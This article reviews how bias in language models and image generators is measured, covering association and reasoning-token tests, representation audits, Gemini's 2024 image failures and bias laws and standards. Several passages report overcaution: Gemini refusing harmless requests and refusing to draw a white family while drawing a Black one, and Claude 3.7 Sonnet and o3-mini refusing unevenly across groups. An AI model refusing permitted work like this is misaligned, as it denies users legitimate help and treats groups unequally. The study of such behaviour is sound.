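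Two searches could differ by chance, so Saliou's employer, the French technology site Next, repeated and extended the experiment with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three seemed to favour the Western nationalities tested and disfavour several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented *gitans*, a French word for Romani people, as dangerous from the outset.

BBQ wouldn't detect this problem, because there is no question to get wrong, and StereoTales records the traits of characters, not the warnings given to users. A developer would have found it by putting every nationality into the same sentence, running each version 100 times and counting how often the answer contains an emergency number. The criterion would be an equal rate for all nationalities, so nobody would have to decide what the right rate is.

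### Associations behind polite answers

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who often reject prejudice when asked about it directly. The Implicit Association Test instead measures how fast someone sorts words and faces. In one part, the person presses the same key for white faces and pleasant words, and in another, for Black faces and pleasant words. Many people are slower in the second part, which suggests that they associate white people more closely with pleasant things than Black people.

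Bai and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. They gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and told it to write one of the two after each word. With the groups a and b and the words that stereotypes link to each, the score is:

bias = (share of a's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of b's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

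Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. But the score of 1 probably overstates GPT-4's racial bias. English uses black and white as symbols of bad and good in phrases that have nothing to do with people, such as "a black mood", and the word list didn't make clear that the task was about race. When Bai and colleagues used African names instead, the bias was smaller.

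A forced choice can also exaggerate a slight preference. If a model is only a little more likely to pair "physics" with "boy" than with "girl", and always gives its most likely answer, it will write "boy" every time. In decisions, too, the format matters. When GPT-4 was asked whether female students should study science, yes or no, it answered yes 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the humanities. The gap was much larger when it had to assign one student to each field.

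The best reason to take the word test seriously is that its scores predicted decisions. For each extra point on GPT-4's bias score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. If the chance were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 percent at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have made decisions to match the word pairs it had already written. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists. In one, GPT-4 had to choose whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management.

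Newer studies disagree about whether models show less bias when they reason, that is, when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found that reasoning made no significant difference. Stronger associations again went with more discriminatory choices, this time in medical decisions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91 percent in some settings, but the effect varied with the model and the kind of bias. Both results could be right, since an average over ten models can hide a large improvement in a few.

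### Counting the tokens

To get closer to the reaction times in the human test, Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens that a reasoning model wrote before it answered. Each prompt listed men's and women's names and words for career and family, then gave a rule, either the stereotyped one (men go with career, women with family) or the reverse. The model only had to follow the rule to sort a name such as Steve.

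Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models. Four models usually wrote more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53 percent more on average, and in nine of its ten tests the difference was between 0.53 and 1.26 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. The effects for DeepSeek-R1 were smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in the tests of race and gender, writing about 67 more tokens for the stereotyped rule about careers. Developers have since replaced these three models.

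The extra tokens show bias in the statistical sense, because the model has learned that some pairings are more likely than others. The case for bias in the moral sense is weaker, because a model that follows the rule gives the requested answer either way, and taking longer to reach it doesn't wrong anyone.

The extra tokens may also just reflect difficulty. All five models wrote more when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, although no injustice is involved there. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that reasoning models form a quick first guess and write at length when their later reasoning conflicts with it. A model whose first guess for Steve is "career" would then need more text to arrive at "family". This doesn't rule out bias, since the first guess could come from a stereotype.

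Caution is the most likely explanation for Claude's results. Its reasoning often included comments on whether the task was about bias, which were rare in the other models' available reasoning. It also included the name of the Implicit Association Test 1,672 times. A model that objects to a stereotype will write more when the rule matches the stereotype. But the test's name appeared more often when the rule went against the stereotype, so caution doesn't explain everything. It is also unclear how much the written reasoning steps affect the answer. Quanta Magazine describes research in which removing half of them barely changed a model's performance.

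The refusals are easier to interpret. Nearly all of them came from the three tests that paired white and Black Americans' names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

| Model | Prompts refused | Share of refusals under the stereotyped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 6% | 15% |

Claude mostly refused to link Black people's names with unpleasant words. o3-mini refused far more often when the names were white people's than when they were Black people's. This is unequal treatment in the output itself, and identifying it doesn't require interpreting token counts.

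Researchers could test whether difficulty alone explains the extra tokens by adding pairings that are just as rare in ordinary writing but involve no social group. If those pairings took as many extra tokens as "women and career", difficulty would be enough to explain the gap. They could also check, in separate prompts, whether the models with the largest gaps make the most stereotyped decisions about real tasks, such as who should lead which workshop.

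## Inclusion as a measurable criterion: who is shown and who is left out

An image generator can leave some people out even if it treats all its users alike and never insults anyone. Guidelines that call for inclusion are partly about this, but they use the word for four things. The simplest is presence, which means that members of a group appear in the outputs. The second is variety in how a group's members appear, so that disabled people, for example, aren't always shown in wheelchairs. The third is service in one's own language and culture, which means that a chatbot answers a question in Swahili as well as the same question in English, and that its answers fit how things work where the user lives. The fourth is a say in how developers build the system.

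Anyone with access to a system can count who appears in its outputs. Variety and service take more work to measure, but the evidence for them is also there. The outputs don't show who had a say in development, so an auditor has to ask the company.

### Counting the people in the pictures

To measure presence, an auditor chooses a prompt that does not specify a group, such as "a person who works as a surgeon", and generates many images. People or software then label the person in each image by group, and the auditor compares each group's share with a target.

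Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, did this for race with 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, an American place or a surname. They ran every prompt 100 times on each of three generators, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the faces, and took their targets from the US census. They summarised the differences with the total variation distance (TVD):

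TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is group x's share of the images and Q(x) is its share of the target. Total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the images and the target have no group in common. Suppose 80 of 100 generated lawyers are white, 10 are Black and 10 are Asian, and the target is 60, 20 and 20. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and TVD is half their sum, or 0.2. To meet the target, 20 of the 100 images would have to show someone from a different group.

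### Which surgeons?

The formula works with any target, so the auditor has to choose one. In May 2023, 15.9 percent of the surgeons OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated were women. The table compares that share with four targets, using an illustrative threshold of 0.05. With two groups, TVD is the absolute difference between the observed and target shares of women.

| Target | Women in the target | TVD | Result |
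|---|---|---|---|
| Practising US surgeons | 14.7% | 0.01 | pass |
| US surgeons in training | 35.8% | 0.20 | fail |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.34 | fail |
| World population | about 50% | 0.34 | fail |

The results for race were similar. Of DALL-E 2's surgeons, 22.6 percent were not white, compared with 22.8 percent of practising surgeons and 37.4 percent of trainees. Two other generators failed against every target, so they left women out whichever target is right. Midjourney drew no women as surgeons, and women made up 1.8 percent of Stable Diffusion's surgeons.

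A target that matches the workforce is accurate, but it reproduces past exclusion in new images. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5 percent of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. The target also depends on the country. *Seeing Is Believing?*, a study of British medicine, compared AI images of doctors in 30 specialties with figures from the National Health Service in England. Women made up 18 percent of the doctors in the images, compared with 53 percent in the NHS figures.

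Equal shares are easy to define for women and men, but for race they depend on how many categories the auditor uses. With two categories, "white" and "not white", half the surgeons should be white. With four categories, white, Black, Asian and Hispanic, only a quarter should be.

According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, OpenAI began adjusting DALL-E's pictures in 2022 towards the diversity of the world's population whenever a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. This suits a product with users everywhere, but a hospital in Oslo or Lagos would get many pictures of surgeons who don't look like its own. Using the world's population as the reference instead of a country's can also reverse a ranking of generators. Of the three that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the US census, with an average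 TVD of 0.45 compared with 0.31 for the other two. But it drew many Asian people, and in that respect it was closer to the world's population.

The most sensible target for who is shown depends on the user's purpose. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* recommends matching the workforce when the aim is to depict the profession as it is, and a more equal mix when the aim is equity. Images for a hospital's annual report would therefore match the workforce, while a poster to recruit students would show a more equal mix. The prompt "a surgeon" doesn't reveal the purpose, but an auditor can add it, for example "for a leaflet about surgeons in American hospitals today".

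Mucher and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of target to the schools and other institutions that buy these systems. That is reasonable for an auditor, but a school can't pass or fail a generator until it has chosen a target.

Separate targets for race and gender can also miss people who belong to two groups. A set of 50 Black men and 50 white women would meet a target of half women and half Black people without including any Black women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that finds the largest deviation from the targets across a list of groups, including overlapping ones. If the list included Black women with a target of 25 percent, the measure would show the 25-point gap.

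### When the labels are wrong

A count of faces is only as good as the labels. Suppose half the faces from a generator are women. The labelling software recognises 97 percent of the women and 85 percent of the men, so it labels 15 percent of the men as women. The measured share of women is then:

(0.50 × 0.97) + (0.50 × 0.15) = 0.56

The software measures a perfectly balanced generator as producing 56 percent women and 44 percent men. Generating more images only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. The software could also hide a real skew, since it would measure a generator that drew 43 percent women as exactly balanced.

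This calculation follows the model that Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) set out in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. If the two accuracies are known, the auditor can reverse it:

true share = (0.56 − 0.15) / (0.97 − 0.15) = 0.50

To test the correction, Teo and colleagues had people label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, and 64.2 percent were labelled as women. Software that recognised 80 percent of women and 92 percent of men put the share at 53.2 percent, which would have hidden most of the skew. The correction raised the estimate to 63.6 percent. They also found that some published improvements in fairness were smaller than the labelling errors in their own tests, so those improvements may not be real.

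The correction needs a true answer to measure accuracy against, and for race there isn't one, because a generated person has no ancestry. Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 images and reached a kappa of 0.786, but for the category "Hispanic" the agreement between them and Gemini was only 0.463. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, raters disagreed about gender in one image out of 1,200 and about ethnicity in 176. *Beyond the stereotypes*, a study of images of anaesthetists, reports agreement on race ranging from 0.13 for one set of pictures to 0.87 for another.

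Some critics object to labelling perceived race or gender at all, because the label is a guess from appearance that many people would resent a stranger making about them. "Hispanic", for example, covers people of any appearance. Two-way gender labels make it impossible to count non-binary people, a limit that Teo (2024) acknowledges in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Modelling*. Mucher and colleagues combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "other", partly because labelling software is most reliable for Black, Asian and white faces. An audit can therefore fail to count some of the groups most likely to be missing from a model's outputs.

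The best reply is that viewers also can judge only by appearance. If every surgeon in a textbook looks white to the pupils, a label that records how the surgeons look measures the right thing. This reply justifies claims about how pictures look to particular viewers, but not claims about anyone's identity.

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories but introduces other errors, because lighting and shadow change the colour of a face. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, even the blush on women's cheeks affected the measurement. An auditor who has to use racial labels can at least have several people label each image, and then publish how often the labellers disagreed.

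### Image audits up to 2026

Early audits of image generators found strong defaults in who was shown. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes 2023 work by Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) cites research in which Midjourney and DALL-E mostly drew men when prompted for a "genius". Developers have since replaced those generators.

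Newer generators still show these defaults. An audit in January 2026 collected 1,600 images from each of two commercial generators, using neutral prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Software labelled the faces as follows.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 |
| Asian | 0 | 6 |

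If a group doesn't appear in 1,600 images, its true share of the model's output is very probably below 0.2 percent (roughly 3/1,600). These results would fail whether the benchmark was the American population, the world's population or equal shares, and only enormous labelling errors would change that. The people shown were also young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Google's model and 31.7 for OpenAI's, and there were few children or old people.

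In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues published a study that found a similar pattern with more specific prompts. All three generators under-represented Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed a smaller share of Black people than the census for every prompt where the census share was above 5 percent, including "a person from Baltimore". But all three came close to the census figures for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. The researchers chose cheap, fast versions of the models, so the results may not hold for the better versions.

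Large differences between developers' models suggest that the skew is not inevitable. In the study of hospital leadership, 86.5 percent of the executives DALL-E depicted were men, compared with 69.5 percent for Midjourney and 50.3 percent for Imagen. Nearly half of the executives DALL-E depicted looked younger than 40, which is implausible for people who run hospitals.

Asking for diversity in the prompt has mixed results. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested such requests on five occupations. Imagen 4.0 produced a much wider range of people, while DALL-E 3's output changed little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

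### Present, but all alike

A group can meet its target share and still appear in only one way. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* distinguishes representational bias (who is in the picture) from presentation bias (how they look). Disability is a clear example of presentation bias.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, ran 352 prompts 20 times each on 17 models, which gave 119,680 images. Some prompts mentioned a disability, as in "photo of a disabled person reading a book", and others didn't. For all the models, "disabled" and "mobility impaired" mostly produced images of people with wheelchairs. Blind people were often shown wearing blindfolds, which they don't need.

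To measure variety, they used the Vendi score:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. The score estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. For 20 images, it is 1 if all are identical and 20 if they have nothing in common. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted the images into ten clusters by appearance. The two clusters full of wheelchairs scored 1.96, and the cluster with the largest share of non-disabled people scored 2.85.

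The wheelchair pictures also scored highest on a widely used measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Training a model to score higher on that measure could therefore make wheelchairs even more common in its pictures.

Age changed too. Old white women were almost 20 times as common in pictures of a "mobility impaired" person as in pictures that mentioned no impairment, while young white men were about a third as common. Some of this difference is accurate because disability becomes more common with age, but a factor of 20 is probably too large. Software assigned the labels, and no disabled people checked them.

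Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, found the same default in two older generators. Pictures of "a person with a disability" looked more like pictures of people with mobility impairments than those of blind or deaf people. In depictions of mental disorders, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures got the more negative score from automatic sentiment analysis, but human raters judged DALL-E 3's more negative, so automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings.

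Mucher and colleagues compared how similar faces were within and between racial groups. In all three models, the faces of people labelled Black resembled one another more than those of any other group. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest range of skin tones but also the most similar faces, so a test that measured only skin tone would have overrated the model. Face-recognition software may itself be worse at telling darker faces apart, which would exaggerate the result. Running the same software on photographs of real people would show how large this effect is.

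In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) used software to rate the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators. White faces scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than Black faces on one measure. The gap was 0.23 in photographs of real people, so the software's own bias can't explain the whole gap among the generated faces.

In the same study, 570 people rated job candidates. Those who had first seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated photographs of real candidates lower and recommended fewer of them for an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The appearance of generated people can therefore affect how real people are treated, at least in an experiment.

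Reducing differences between groups can also reduce variety within them. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) asked generators for objects, such as cars, belonging to people from different groups. Adding an instruction to avoid bias made the groups' objects more alike, but in GPT Image 1 and Qwen it also made the objects within each group less varied, as they converged on a new, safe default. Flux.2 Pro improved on both measures, so the trade-off is avoidable.

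### Gemini's soldiers

The best-known attempt to meet a diversity target is Google's Gemini chatbot, and it failed publicly. Google let Gemini generate images of people in early February 2024. Within about three weeks, users had spread its images of America's Founding Fathers as Black men, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a screenshot in which it declined to draw a white family because the request specified a race, although it drew a Black family when asked.

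Google paused the feature, and its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained why on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to account for prompts that should clearly not show a range. He said the model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests. A few days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

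A hidden rewriting step was probably part of the cause. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that the chatbot reworded each request and passed it to a separate model, Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. Maginative reports that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, found a way to display the reworded requests and saw that they explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean rewriting instructions, further training or both.

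It is unclear how often Gemini refused to draw white people. In *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*, Popular Science could not reproduce users' complaints about pictures without a historical setting. Google admitted that Gemini had refused excessively, but the rate can't be determined from screenshots.

The historical pictures show the problem with a fixed target. A rule to vary race and gender works for "someone walking a dog" but produces false history for "a German soldier in 1943". An auditor who used only neutral prompts would have missed this and given Gemini a high mark for inclusion. Gemini's refusal to draw a white family when it would draw a Black one was a separate fault, because no diversity target requires that unequal treatment.

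*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that penalises both too little diversity and too much. In 20 of its 60 prompts, such as "farmer", the people shown should vary. In the other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", gender or race is fixed. Recall falls when a possible group is missing, so a generator that draws only male farmers has a recall of 1/2 for gender. Precision falls when a group appears that shouldn't, so a generator that draws popes of both sexes has a precision of 1/2.

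Most of the nine generators tested had high precision and low recall, so they rarely made Gemini's mistake but showed too narrow a range of people. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall and lower precision. It also came first on F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A generator with precision and recall of 0.8 would have a combined score of 0.8, while one with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 would have a combined score of 0.67. A publisher of history textbooks might still prefer the second, since its historical scenes would never include people who would not have been there.

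Friedrich and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a language model decided which attributes should vary for each prompt, then added them to the text. With this step, Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat Firefly on all three scores. The episode is therefore a good argument against targets that ignore context, but only a weak one against diversity targets in general. As with tests of difference awareness, somebody still has to decide the correct answer for each prompt. Friedrich and colleagues list "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which is hard to defend.

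Two years later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had the opposite fault. It drew no Black or Asian people in 1,600 pictures made from neutral prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the auditor sent prompts straight to the model, while the 2024 chatbot reworded them first. Google DeepMind says it evaluates a newer model, Nano Banana 2, for representation.

### One's own language and place

A text chatbot can leave people out by serving them badly. Hagendorff found complaints in the research literature that non-English safety tests were lacking, and that systems impose the values of the places where they were built on other cultures. The study of stories in ten languages described earlier is one response to the first complaint, but it measured stereotypes, and a chatbot could avoid them in Swahili and still give poor answers.

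A test of how well a chatbot serves different users would compare the quality of the answers they get. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 400 everyday questions in English and the same 400 in Swahili. It answers 368 of the English questions correctly, or 92 percent. In Swahili, a content filter blocks 40 questions, and the chatbot answers 331 of the other 360 correctly. If the auditor ignores the blocked questions, the Swahili score is also 92 percent and there is no gap. If the auditor counts them as failures, the Swahili score is 83 percent, a gap of 9 points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The second score is closer to what a Swahili speaker would experience.

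Translated questions can measure a language gap but not a cultural one. If someone in Peru asks in Spanish how to register a birth, an answer that is right for Spain is useless to them. People who live in a place have to write the questions about it and mark the answers.

Image generators can also change one part of a stereotype and keep the rest. In 2023, when prompts for surgeons named Nigeria or China, the generators drew more surgeons who weren't white, but the share of women stayed the same. Surnames can also reduce the variety of faces. In Mucher's audit, Imagen 4 Fast drew especially similar faces for Nguyen, Kim and Tran, even though generators usually gave people with distinctive surnames the expected race.

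### Why absence is hard to notice

Leaving a group out is a distributional harm, so it is visible only across many outputs, and only to someone who knows which groups to expect. A single picture of a white woman can't show that a model almost never draws anyone who isn't white. An insult, by contrast, appears in a single output, where a user can screenshot it and a filter can detect it. The Gemini pictures spread because one image of a dark-skinned Nazi soldier was likewise enough to show the mistake.

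Detecting the omission of a small group takes a large sample. If a group makes up 1 percent of the target, a generator that shows it at exactly that rate still has a 37 percent chance of producing no members in 100 images (0.99¹⁰⁰). An auditor would need about 300 images for an absence to be good evidence of omission, and about 3,000 if the group makes up 0.1 percent.

Labelling errors can also completely hide a group's absence. Suppose the generator never draws the group, but the software wrongly gives the group's label to 1 percent of the people it does draw. The measured share is then 1 percent, exactly on target. A person who checked every image with a rare label would catch this, and the check would take little time because there are so few such images.

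Some groups are missing from the tests as well. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite figures showing that cognitive disabilities are the most common kind in the United States, affecting 13.8 percent of adults, compared with 12.2 percent for mobility impairments. They left cognitive disabilities out of their benchmark because these have few visible signs. That is practical, but it means the benchmark can't detect whether generators leave out people with cognitive disabilities. Captions or short stories might be a better place to look for them.

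Filters can remove people from the data before a model is trained. Tian and colleagues describe how OpenAI took violent and sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, found that this had skewed the remaining data, and gave some images more weight to restore the balance. Alvero and colleagues cite research on filters that select training images for their beauty and rate pictures of some groups as higher quality than others. A developer can check for this by comparing each group's share of the data before and after filtering, but outsiders usually can't because they don't have the data.

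## Laws and official standards that set a pass mark

Researchers and companies designed most of the tests described so far, and they either chose their own thresholds or set none. A government can require a system to reach a set score, as China has done for generative AI. American agencies adopted a numerical threshold for hiring in 1978, but it applies to decisions about applicants. Other authorities mostly require companies to look for bias and keep records, but don't set an acceptable level of bias.

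### Ninety percent in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to prevent discrimination when selecting training data, building a model and running the service, but include no method for checking compliance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, provided a test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document set a clear standard for the security assessment that the measures require.

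The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China built on that document to create a national standard, GB/T 45654 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discriminatory content. Eight of these cover discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and the ninth covers any other kind. The other 22 risks range from inciting people to subvert state power to infringing copyright.

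The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each kind of discrimination, and updates it every month. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the model's answers, while software judges the answers to a similar draw. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

Under this pass mark, a model could give a discriminatory answer to every question about ethnicity, region, gender and age and still pass, as long as it made no other mistakes. With 50 questions on each of nine kinds of discrimination, a bank of 2,000 would contain 450 such questions. A draw of 1,000 would contain about 225 of them, or 25 of each kind. Four kinds would therefore account for about 100 questions, which is the number the model may fail.

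The minimum is a fixed number of questions, not a share of the bank, so a larger bank makes the test weaker. If 450 of 5,000 questions concern discrimination, a draw of 1,000 contains about 90 of them. A model that failed all of those and passed the rest would score about 91 percent.

A separate 90 percent minimum for each kind of discrimination would close this gap, but it would need more questions. With 25 answers, the margin of error around 90 percent is about 12 percentage points. For the pooled score, with 1,000 answers, it is about 1.9 points. Even so, a model whose true rate is 89 percent has about a one in six chance of passing on a single sample of that size.

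The test questions target the listed risks, and most users ask about other things, so the share of discriminatory answers in daily use should be much lower than the one in ten that the pass mark allows. But the test judges each answer separately, so it can't detect a skew across answers, and a model that made every nurse a woman could score 100 percent.

The standard also lists the grounds of discrimination but does not define what makes an answer discriminatory. Providers have to write their own criteria for recognising each risk. Two companies could therefore apply the same pass mark to different things, for example if only one of them counted a villain's prejudiced speech in a story as discriminatory.

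A model could pass by refusing to talk about women or minorities, so the standard also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer, which include questions about gender, age, ethnicity and health. This safeguard is sensible but has the same weakness as the main test. If 20 of 500 questions concern ethnicity, a draw of 300 contains about 12 of them. Because the model may refuse up to 15 of the 300, it could refuse every question about ethnicity and still pass.

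The letters GB/T mark a standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But this standard supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a provider that needs to register has a strong reason to follow it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are.

### Duties and delays in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address bias but sets no score they must meet. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires them to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the duty could cover a chatbot sold for that purpose.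 However, the examination concerns the data, and a model can produce skewed text for reasons the data alone wouldn't reveal, such as its later training.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

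Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the documents they must keep. The list of contents, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". This is a process indicator, so a developer meets it by describing its methods, regardless of the results.

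The July regulation also makes some bias tests easier to run. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which an auditor may need to compare groups. The new Article 4a lets developers and users of any AI system process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, including that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. A test with invented CVs and names therefore wouldn't need this permission, which is more useful for finding out what happens to real applicants. Outside high-risk systems, the article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

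A European standard could in principle supply the missing pass mark. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission asked for a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the Act's rules on data. In November 2026 the German standards body DIN listed it as a draft. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the system's provider and deployer (the organisation that uses it) according to their own specification. If that wording survives, companies will have some freedom to decide which differences count, but the Act's own duty will still cover discrimination that EU law prohibits.

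BSI, the British standards body, has opened for comment a draft standard on AI risks that leaves the threshold to companies. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, explains that agreement is hard because people dispute what bias is. It also lists an existing European specification on unwanted bias, which covers classification and regression (predicting numbers) but not open-ended text. COMPL-AI does score language models, but it has no legal force.

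### Four-fifths

The four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical threshold in discrimination law, comes from guidelines on hiring tests that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The employer can defend the test by showing that it measures something the job requires.

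Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a chatbot recommends 60 of the men and 45 of the women for interview. The impact ratio is:

(45/200) / (60/200) = 0.225/0.30 = 0.75

This is below 0.8, so the chatbot fails. But the difference of 7.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8.6 points, so it could be due to chance. If a million men and a million women applied, and 30 percent of the men and 28.5 percent of the women got an interview, the ratio would be 0.95. The chatbot would pass the rule of thumb even though 15,000 fewer women than men got an interview. Under the guidelines, agencies can discount a ratio based on small numbers, and they can act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant.

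A ratio takes account of how selective the employer is, unlike a gap in percentage points. Selection rates of 90 and 75 percent pass with a ratio of 0.83, while rates of 4 and 3 percent fail with a ratio of 0.75. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers give a ratio of 0.67.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios if they use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. The ratios must come from an independent audit done in the past year and be broken down by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own figure. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median.

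The city's law has no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, at least until someone sued under ordinary discrimination law. The law also applies only to tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. A chatbot that summarised each CV in two paragraphs and left the decision to the manager might fall outside it, even if the summaries consistently made women sound weaker.

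### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. He argued in the order that such rules push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Supporters of the rules reply that a neutral-looking policy can exclude people just as effectively as an openly discriminatory one, and that intent to discriminate is very hard to prove. Intent may be even harder to prove with a language model, because a developer can build one that treats groups unequally without meaning to.

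Rejected applicants can still sue despite the President's order, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. But they have to find the evidence themselves, and an applicant normally sees only her own result.

Colorado has also narrowed its law. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new version applies to automated tools used for "consequential decisions" about people but drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

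When a tool materially influences such a decision, companies will instead have transparency and documentation duties, and consumers will have certain rights. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the law drops the annual impact assessments and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Officials can check whether a company sent a notice or kept a record much more easily than whether it took reasonable care, which may be part of the new law's appeal to both sides.

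### Unbiased as truthful and neutral

The federal government has adopted its own definition of unbiased AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued the instructions that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

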